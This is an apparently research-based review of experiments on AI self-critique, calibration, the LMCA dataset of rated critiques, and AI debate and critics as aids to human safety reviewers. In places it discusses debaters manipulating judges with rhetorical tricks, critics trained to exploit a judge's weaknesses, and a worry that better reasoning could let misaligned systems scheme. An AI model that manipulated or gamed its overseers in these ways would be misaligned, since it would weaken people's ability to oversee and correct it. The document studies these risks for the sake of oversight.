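Five reviewers make too few judgments in a year to test their own procedure, but a language model can make thousands in a day. Programming tasks also have automated tests that show whether a proposed fix works. This makes the effect of self-critique much easier to measure in AI models than in people. However, safety reviewers would mostly want models to judge objections to arguments that can't be checked this way, and that ability is harder to measure.

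### Asking a model to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that usually require changes to several files. For each fix, a fresh copy of the model that wrote it read the fix and the surrounding code and, without seeing the test results, estimated the probability that the fix worked.

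In an ordinary review, the model was asked only for that probability. In a bug search, it was told that its job was to find problems, and it reported these before giving the probability. The table compares the two. The average estimates after a bug search are calculated from the overconfidence figures.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
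| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, ordinary review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, bug search | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

In ordinary reviews, the models were overconfident by 34 to 55 percentage points, far more than people were in most of the trivia experiments. The bug search reduced their overconfidence by about 12 to 15 points and improved every Brier score. But answering 50% for every fix would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any of the models achieved even after searching for bugs.

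The bug search also reduced confident errors. In ordinary reviews, the models gave 72% of the failed fixes at least a 70% chance of working, compared with 45% after a bug search. But subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would also have pushed many of them below 70%, so the estimates for successful fixes are needed to tell whether the search lowered confidence mainly in the failed ones.

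GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount on successful and failed fixes. Gemini lowered its estimates by 0.18 on failed fixes and 0.05 on successful ones, and Claude by 0.16 and 0.08. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = .18 and .09). Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 (95% CI 0.42 to 0.67) to 0.64 (95% CI 0.51 to 0.76), but the intervals overlap heavily.

Judging from those intervals, an experiment would need roughly 400 to 800 tasks to have a good chance of detecting an improvement as large as Claude's. An ordinary review cost $0.23 per task and a bug search $0.52, so doing both for every task would cost between $300 and $600 per model, far less than recruiting more than a hundred human reviewers.

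One task shows what a useful critique looks like. A fix for the website Open Library was meant to make the site return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible addition to a list of fields and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, found that a later step would leave the new field out of the output, and gave the fix a 25% chance; the fix failed. On another task, the bug-hunting reviewer mentioned "minor concerns" but still gave 85% to a fix that failed, compared with 92% from the ordinary reviewer.

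Anybody can check the Open Library objection by reading a few lines of code. Many objections to safety arguments are harder to check, so a bug search is probably a favourable test of self-critique.

Rescaling GPT-5.2 Codex's ordinary estimates improved calibration more than the bug search did (an average error of 0.01 versus 0.30), but rescaling requires a record of which past judgments were right. A safety team without such a record could still ask for a bug search to get less overconfident estimates.

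### Before and during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their chances of success before anyone had written a fix. For all three models, these estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, despite being based on less information. The AUROC was 0.62 versus 0.58 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.53 versus 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 versus 0.55 for Claude.

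None of these differences was significant on its own. If there were no real difference, the early estimate would still come out ahead for all three models about one time in eight, or more often if the models find the same tasks hard. But Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that once a model has seen a neat piece of code, it may judge how good the code looks instead of how hard the problem was. In one case, a model gave itself a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer shown the finished fix wrote that the logic seemed sound and gave it 82%, but the fix failed.

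A safety team could apply this by asking a model or a person how hard a claim would be to establish before showing them the developer's argument for it. If the argument then seems surprisingly convincing, the team may have reason to check whether the developer addressed the difficulty or just left it out.

Doubts that arose during the work were less useful. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of the chance of success when an attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%. It was overconfident by 10 points at the halfway mark and underconfident by 10 points at 75%, but its AUROC was 0.52 at both, barely better than guessing. Claude lost more confidence on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

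Agreement between models was also a poor indicator of accuracy. Before any work began, all three made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. After a bug search, they agreed on only 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. The share of all tasks on which they agreed and were right rose from about 11% to 17%. Because one set of predictions came before the work and the other after it, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions. Still, it shows that three AI reviewers who approve the same safety argument may just share the same optimism.

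Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with newer models, which can solve more tasks of this kind. A model that succeeds more often becomes less overconfident even if its estimates stay the same. If GPT-5.2 Codex had fixed 70% of the problems and still given an average estimate of 73%, its overconfidence would have been 3 points instead of 38, even if it were no better at recognising its failures. A repeat would therefore have to report the AUROC as well.

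### Too little doubt and too much

One cause of overconfidence is the chat format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) multiple-choice questions with one of the four options already filled in. The same answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in some conversations and in the user's message in others. The researchers then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

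Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the word "true", 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". The paper's summary reports an effect of up to 26%, but individual results ranged from 1.5 to 46 points.

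The researchers assigned these answers to the models, trying all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Models still favoured whichever answer was presented as their own. This design also makes it harder to interpret the remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose, which is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it. The remedy improved calibration, but with so many wrong answers, anything that lowered confidence in all the answers would have done so. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

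The chat format also accounts for only a small part of the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model with the version from before its developer trained it to follow instructions. That training raised the average calibration error by about 13 points, and the chat format added about 3 more. The reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues were still very overconfident even though they received each fix as another agent's work. Pasting a safety argument into a new conversation as someone else's before asking for a critique takes almost no effort, but it is unlikely to remove most of the overconfidence.

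Models can also doubt themselves too much. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two numbers was a city's latitude. They then gave each model the stated accuracy of an adviser, described as another model, and either said that the adviser had chosen the same number, said that it had chosen the other one, or hid its choice. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could vary its answer and accuracy. They could also hide a model's own first answer from it, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

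Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. When the first answer was visible and the model received no opposing advice, it never changed its answer.

To find out whether the model reacted too strongly to advice, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner who follows the laws of probability. Suppose the reasoner is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The reasoner's confidence should fall to

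(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

If the adviser agrees, an ideal reasoner's confidence should rise from 80% to 90%. Disagreement should shift its confidence by more than that, but not enough to change its answer in this example. The models gave opposing advice much more weight than an ideal reasoner would, and much more than they gave supporting advice. Larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, showed the same general pattern.

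A model may therefore doubt its own argument too little when it reviews the argument itself, and too much when it reads someone else's objections. These errors don't reliably cancel out. A forceful but mistaken objection may lower the rating of a sound argument too far, while a flawed argument may keep too high a rating because nobody has challenged it.

The second error matters especially for systems in which one model criticises an argument and another gives a verdict. Like a devil's advocate, a critic told to attack everything will object even to a sound argument, so the objection alone isn't evidence against the argument. A judge that is too sensitive to opposition may lower its estimate anyway. In the latitude experiment, the model at least had information about how often its adviser was right. A team could give its AI judge the same information by recording how many of the critic's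 earlier objections turned out to be valid.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old and, in many cases, small. The newest models may be less stubborn or less easily swayed, so a team would have to test the model it plans to use.

### Rating objections to contested arguments

To avoid ignoring objections or giving in to all of them, a judge has to recognise which ones are good. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have built a test of this ability called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). LMCA covers questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, in subjects such as philosophy, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

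Each item pairs a text arguing for a position with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. Centrality measures how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false. Strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position's credibility that the critique removes, and the overall rating starts from this product. Correctness is the share of the critique's own statements that are true, so an irrelevant critique can still be entirely correct. Other scales cover clarity, irrelevant content and whether the critique sticks to one issue.

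The rubric includes an abstract example that is easily adapted to a safety argument. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't do serious damage, because either it lacks the necessary hacking skills or the company's monitoring would catch it. The developer gives each reason an independent 50% chance of being true, so the chance that at least one is true is 75%. A critic attacks the claim about hacking skills. If that claim were false, the chance would fall from 75% to 50%, a loss of one third, so the critique has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique is half convincing, its strength is 0.5, and centrality times strength is about 0.17. The chance that the model can't do serious damage should then fall by about 17% of its original value, from 75% to 62.5%.

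Under the rubric, a critique that says only that the position doesn't justify its claims should usually get a strength of zero. But adding bad objections to a good one doesn't usually reduce the critique's strength score. A critique with one devastating objection and nine bad ones can get full marks for strength and lose marks only for correctness and the overall rating. This suits a team that wants to find problems and has time to read all ten objections, but not a team that wants to know how worried to be.

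One item shows how a model can overrate a flawed critique. Many philosophers hold that no one can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The position text offers a counterexample: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is plausible but mistaken, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

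Another critique points to the second premise instead. Saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1. The two critiques begin with the same sentence and reach the same conclusion, so a reviewer who read them quickly could easily mistake the bad one for the good one.

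### The size of the dataset and the scores

Published counts for LMCA differ because the dataset has grown. The LMCA paper appeared online in July 2026, but its text dates from September 2025, when the dataset had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. Some critiques had several raters, so there were 1,458 individual ratings. By August 2026, when Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) published *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, the dataset had 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The earlier number of ratings is close to the later number of critiques only by coincidence.

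According to Epoch AI's page about the benchmark, the score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. A model that exactly reproduced the experts' ratings would score 100, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some random error that no model could predict.

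Correlation measures discrimination, not calibration. If experts rated three critiques 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a model rated them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation would be perfect. But a safety reviewer who took the model's ratings literally would think that the first critique, a trivial objection, removed about 40% of an argument's credibility. In 2025, only a few of the best models had a smaller mean squared error than would result from giving every critique the dataset's average rating, which was a little over 0.3. A team would need to rescale these ratings before using them to adjust its estimates.

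LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from multiple-choice questions on decision theory, on which the best models already score close to full marks. The last 20% measures whether a model's answers are consistent, such as whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, but its absence doesn't show that the answers are correct.

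In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The estimated ceiling is about 91 (60% of 85, plus full marks on the other two parts). Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so newer models have probably scored higher. Cooper and colleagues loosely predicted that LMCA would begin to approach its ceiling in about a year.

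It is unclear how well models judge objections about AI safety in particular. Neither the paper nor the announcement of the index gives a separate score for that subject, and only a small minority of the items in the early version were about AI safety or decision theory. A model trained on a lot of moral philosophy might rate objections to utilitarianism well but have difficulty rating an objection to a new method of monitoring AI systems.

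### How far the experts agree

The quality of a score based on expert ratings depends on the experts. To check the ratings, Cooper and colleagues compared other raters with Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique. The table shows the average difference from her first ratings across the scales, with more weight on the overall rating. Smaller numbers mean closer agreement.

| Rater | Critiques | Rater's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference on the same critiques |
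|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5, the best model at the time, agreed with Cooper less than her colleagues did, but the gap was only about 0.05 to 0.07.

In a more demanding check, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only if the arguments persuaded them, not because others disagreed. Before the discussion, the raters' average differences from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's average difference was 0.169.

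Most of the raters' large disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail a critique needed to refute it. AI-written critiques were particularly hard to rate when they made a correct point and then added an example that suggested the model hadn't understood it. The raters had to decide how much credit to give a point that may have been right by accident.

Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving people. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. One expert gave this critique an overall rating of 0.13 and another gave it 0.70. They disagreed about whether the proposal's supporters would already have taken such an obvious objection into account. The same problem comes up in safety reviews, where a developer may have considered an objection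 carefully and left it out of the document.

Cooper's ratings also provide a small test of self-review. Before seeing her colleagues' ratings, she rechecked most of hers. Her first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, and her rechecked ones by 0.077. She could consult ratings from the best AI judges, but felt that they helped much less than taking a second look. This is encouraging because the material is closer to safety arguments than trivia is. But the final average included her own ratings, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. She had also made many of her first ratings under earlier versions of the rubric, so some of the gain may have come from clearer instructions.

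### The limits of relying on one rater

Cooper had rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques by August 2026, and for more than half of them hers was the only rating. A high LMCA score therefore mostly means that a model's judgments agree with those of one careful and experienced researcher.

This doesn't make the ratings arbitrary, since her colleagues reached similar ones independently. The bigger risk is that the raters share a bias, because they work together, have similar interests and helped to develop the same standards. If they all tend to overrate objections that use clever thought experiments, for example, a model with the same tendency will score higher than a model with better judgment. The estimated ceiling of 85 doesn't account for this, because it is based on how much these experts agree. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

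A less obvious problem is that Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest AI judges. She could leave these ratings unchanged, and the dataset includes the originals. But when she changed a rating after rechecking it, she would usually have moved it towards the models' view. Anthropic's decision to question only the employees whose survey answers suggested a higher risk had a similar flaw. Rechecking a random sample as well would show how many mistakes she had made on critiques where she and the models agreed.

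Researchers could learn more by asking a separate group, such as safety engineers or sceptics about AI risk, to rate a few hundred of the same critiques. If a model scored much lower against the new group's ratings than against Cooper's, it would have learned her standards more than how to recognise good objections.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a model's judgment using these ratings. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model much smaller than the leading ones. It rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained it to favour digits close to the expert's rating, then tested it on critiques it hadn't seen.

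The researchers measured how often the model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes when the expert saw a large difference between the two. They split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the model improved in all five. On average, the training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. On only one of the splits, the researchers also tried four times as many passes through the training data. The error there fell from 0.111 to 0.053, compared with 0.076 after the standard training.

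Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 AI-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model gave them an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. It rated only 10% of equally bad human-written critiques that highly. After training, it rated no bad critique of either kind at 0.9 or higher.

The training reduced the ranking error, which a uniform shift alone would have left unchanged. It therefore improved discrimination, which few of the procedures for people have clearly done.

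The model might still have learned something other than good judgment. In LMCA, AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising who wrote each critique. To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the trained model kept its advantage over the original model. When they translated the critiques into Mandarin, the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five tests. Longer training improved its ratings of the Mandarin critiques in the only test where they tried it, which was not one of those two. Rewording removes clues in the phrasing but leaves those in the content, such as a writer's preference for certain standard objections.

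The bad AI-written critiques were also not a typical sample, because the team had used AI judges to choose some of the dataset's critiques, including ones that those judges had wrongly rated highly. The 29% may therefore overstate how often ordinary AI-written objections would fool an untrained model. However, a critic trained to win a judge's approval could fool it more often. The researchers expect this to be a major difficulty if they use the judge to train other models, because those models may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of arguing better.

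Some people think that nobody should try to improve this ability. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AI systems are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning, which prevents somewhat misaligned systems from becoming coherent schemers. Supporters of the work accept that it could make scheming arrive sooner, but expect the benefit to safety research to outweigh that risk.

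### From a good objection to a verdict

Cooper and colleagues chose to rate critiques because this is easier than deciding who is right. The raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This supports the method, but it also means that even if raters judge the strength of objections very well, their ratings may not settle whether a safety argument holds.

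Suppose a reviewer gives a safety argument an 85% chance of holding. An AI judge then rates an objection at 0.5 for centrality and 0.5 for strength, so the objection should remove a quarter of the argument's credibility. Taken literally, this lowers her estimate to about 64%. But the rubric defines these scores for a reader who found the position convincing and hadn't yet considered the objection. If the reviewer had already considered it when she said 85%, her estimate shouldn't change. And if she has already lowered her estimate because of another objection to the same claim, subtracting the full amount for this one would count much of the same doubt twice.

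The ratings also leave out some evidence that a reviewer should use. Under the rubric, an appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength. This makes sense when experts are rating arguments, but a reviewer who learns that most outside specialists distrust a monitoring method has good reason to trust it less, even before she hears their reasons. The developer's reply should also affect her confidence, but LMCA's ratings apply to a critique before anyone has answered it.

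Finally, a judge can rate only the objections that someone has raised. A flawed argument that nobody has read closely may therefore have fewer strong-looking objections than a sound one that many people have examined. Cooper and colleagues have a test of whether models can find objections. One model writes a new critique, and another rates it after seeing three critiques of the same position with their expert ratings. They say the ratings are fairly accurate, but they have not yet included this test in the index.

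LMCA can't show whether rating objections well leads to better verdicts, because its questions were chosen for having no accessible answers. To test this, researchers would need to give an AI judge sound safety arguments and ones with planted flaws, along with good and bad objections to each, and ask for the probability that each argument holds. They could then compare its AUROC with and without the objections. A model that rated objections well but lowered its estimate whenever an argument came with objections would do well on LMCA and badly on this test.

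## People judging with AI critics

An AI critic can raise problems that a reviewer would not have thought of, but the reviewer may be no better at judging the critic's objections than at judging the original argument.

Researchers have tested human judging with AI critics in two main ways. In one, a person reads the objections of a single critic. In the other, called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person reads both sides and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

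Most debate experiments compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The adviser is an advocate, but it acts much like a critic whenever it argues against the answer a person already favours.

### Early experiments

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written, and paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in some of them. Other programmers, with a median of five years' experience in the language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program.

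CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the programmers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques tended to include more invented bugs as well as more real ones. When programmers edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments but added them less often. The edited critiques covered more real problems than programmers found alone and contained fewer invented ones than CriticGPT's own.

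This is good evidence that a critic helps people find errors, but much weaker evidence that it helps them judge whether a program works, because every program in the two test sets had a known bug.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the stories but the judges couldn't, and a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges got 60% of the answers right with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. They were also better calibrated after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

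In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when one person advised them. But with AI in these roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is not a significant difference. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story being debated as the human debaters did, and they kept repeating quotations. Even with human debaters, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

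Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive and had another model judge the results. Its verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when single advisers were. This is encouraging for debate, but the genuine quotations probably helped by giving the judge evidence it could rely on. They also gave judges information they couldn't get otherwise. A safety reviewer is in a similar position when the evidence is in a developer's internal records, but she has less to gain when she can read everything herself.

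### Contested claims

Two more recent experiments used factual claims on which people already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In both experiments, people answered before hearing from the AI and again afterwards.

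| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's accuracy in both experiments, but a single adviser did not improve it in either. On the COVID-19 claims, debate also led to a better Brier score (0.231, compared with 0.335 for a single adviser). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so people who heard a debate did only slightly better than that, and people who heard one adviser did much worse. Both groups were still overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

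Rahman and colleagues also report what happened when the adviser argued against a person's first answer, which is the closest their experiment comes to a single critic. Because there were only two possible answers, the adviser was right exactly when the person was wrong. People gave up 75% of their wrong answers and 51% of their right ones. They responded more to good objections than to bad ones, but their accuracy still fell from 62.8% to 58.7% because more of their first answers were right than wrong.

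At those rates, an adviser who always objects helps only people who start out right less than about 60% of the time. People who are right more often lose more right answers than they gain. A critic told to attack everything could therefore do the most harm to a team's best reviewers, unless those reviewers are also better at resisting bad objections.

In debate, one side always defended the right answer, which gave people who had already chosen it a reason to keep it. They abandoned it only 12% to 20% of the time, depending on their initial confidence. But people who were initially at least 70% confident in a wrong answer corrected it only a third of the time, so debate helped least with the errors that matter most for overconfidence.

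The improvement that Carro and colleagues found is harder to interpret because the debate group's initial accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the adviser group's was near it. If many people in the debate group were unlucky guessers, guessing again would have raised their accuracy. Comparing the two groups' final answers is safer. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point difference is roughly −6 to 24 points.

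The more confident judges in this experiment were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled people who judged a debate alone with people who later discussed one in a group, and found that 61% were right after the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. A team could use such ratings to decide which verdicts need a second look, but it shouldn't treat a rating of 85 as an 85% chance of being right.

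Voting was the best way to combine several people's verdicts. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

### What makes an objection useful

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used models as judges, which let them look more closely at why a critic helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw either the solver's defence of its work alone or that defence along with arguments from a critic, a second copy of the strong model. Unlike a devil's advocate, the critic could agree with the solution.

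Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The judges generally accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made almost no difference.

In all the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The judge in these pairs did some checking of its own for at least 91% of the correct verdicts it reached after a debate, compared with 31% and 53% in the unsuccessful pairs.

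One problem was to write a program that builds a tree, a set of points that branch out from a root. The program receives the number of points, n, and a target, s. The number of points in the branch starting at each point, added up over all the points, must equal s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the solution only rejected targets smaller than n. Without the critic, the judge tried the problem's examples and accepted the solution. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. This is impossible, because the total must be at least 5, so the judge rejected the solution.

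In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The judge included this case in a table of checks, but it invented a special rule for n = 0 that wasn't in the program and confidently dismissed the objection.

Later rounds of argument made little difference. Judges who saw only the critic's opening message reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time in the successful pairs. For a small team, one independent critique may therefore be as useful as a debate and much quicker to read. However, many safety arguments are harder to check than programs and logic puzzles.

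False objections matter too, and how much depends on whether the reviewer can check them. Suppose that 60 of 100 safety arguments are sound, and that a reviewer accepts every argument unless she believes an objection to it. With no critic, she judges 60 arguments correctly. The table shows what happens with three hypothetical critics, first if she believes every objection and then if she checks the objections and judges 80% of them correctly.

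| Critic | Flawed arguments it objects to (of 40) | Sound arguments it objects to (of 60) | Right verdicts, believing everything | Right verdicts, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds most flaws, many false objections | 30 | 30 | 60 | 78 |
| Finds most flaws, few false objections | 30 | 10 | 80 | 82 |
| Misses most flaws, few false objections | 10 | 10 | 60 | 66 |

Checking a critic's objections matters most when many of them are false. A reviewer who accepts them all then does no better than one with no critic. If false objections are rare, she can do well without much checking. But checking objections won't reveal flaws that the critic missed. If the critic has no more information than she does, a lack of objections should reassure her very little.

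Before relying on a critic, a team can measure all of these rates on a few dozen arguments, some known to be sound and others known to be flawed.

### Persuasive debaters

When a judge can't check a claim, she may judge it by how convincing it sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. Each of 369 people read one debate between two AI debaters, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They did not see the story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, technical jargon, faulty logic or repeated appeals to its opening facts.

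The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a trick and 50% of the time when its opponent did. The average shift towards the side using the trick is half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues had first tested the debates on six language models. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates selected for persuasiveness, and the same tricks might have less effect in ordinary debates. The selection is still realistic in one respect, because a developer that trains models to win debates would also select for whatever persuades the judge.

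The tricks didn't lower average accuracy, because the researchers gave them to honest and dishonest debaters equally often. People were right about 51% of the time with or without the tricks, no better than chance. The 107 people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Unlike in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, high confidence was not a sign that someone's verdict was correct.

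These results look much worse than the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. Their judges were trained, had passed a selection test, and could see which quotations were genuine. The people in the detective experiment had one practice round. The stories may also have been harder, since the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether the debates made people more or less accurate.

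People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap that Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order could partly reflect differences between the stories. Still, most people chose the first speaker in both pairs, so order probably matters. A team that uses debate should vary which side goes first for the same argument.

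Noticing the trick might offer some protection. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people named the manipulated side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased. Being familiar with a trick didn't make people less likely to fall for it.

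In a story about a stolen necklace, among people who explained their verdict, those who relied on physical clues such as heel marks were right 29 times out of 34, compared with 4 times out of 16 for those who relied on anything else. Many in the second group had been swayed by the large pockets in a colonel's suit. In the easiest story, however, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Directing reviewers to physical evidence, or its equivalent in a safety case, is worth testing, but this experiment doesn't show that it works.

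### Sharing the model's mistakes

People are most useful as overseers when they are right about something the model gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and how AI help affects it. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of safety questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was being deceptive. For each question, they took the most common answer from three people as the human verdict.

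Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

In one form of help, Sonnet gave people up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Overall human accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. The share of all questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

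The other form of help came from Google's Gemini, which divided each question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help also made people worse at recognising unsafe plans. They identified 90% of the detailed unsafe plans on their own, 81% with Sonnet's help and 85% with Gemini's.

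Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. On the questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't just copying its first choice. The reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing.

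Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of judgments could explain some of the change. They also tested suggested answers and smaller tasks rather than critiques. A critic that points to a specific flaw might make people think harder instead of agreeing with the model. But a critic built from the same model as the system under review may well miss the same flaws, and a reviewer who sees no objection could stop looking. If she records her own verdict before seeing the critique, the team can also see which errors only she would have caught.

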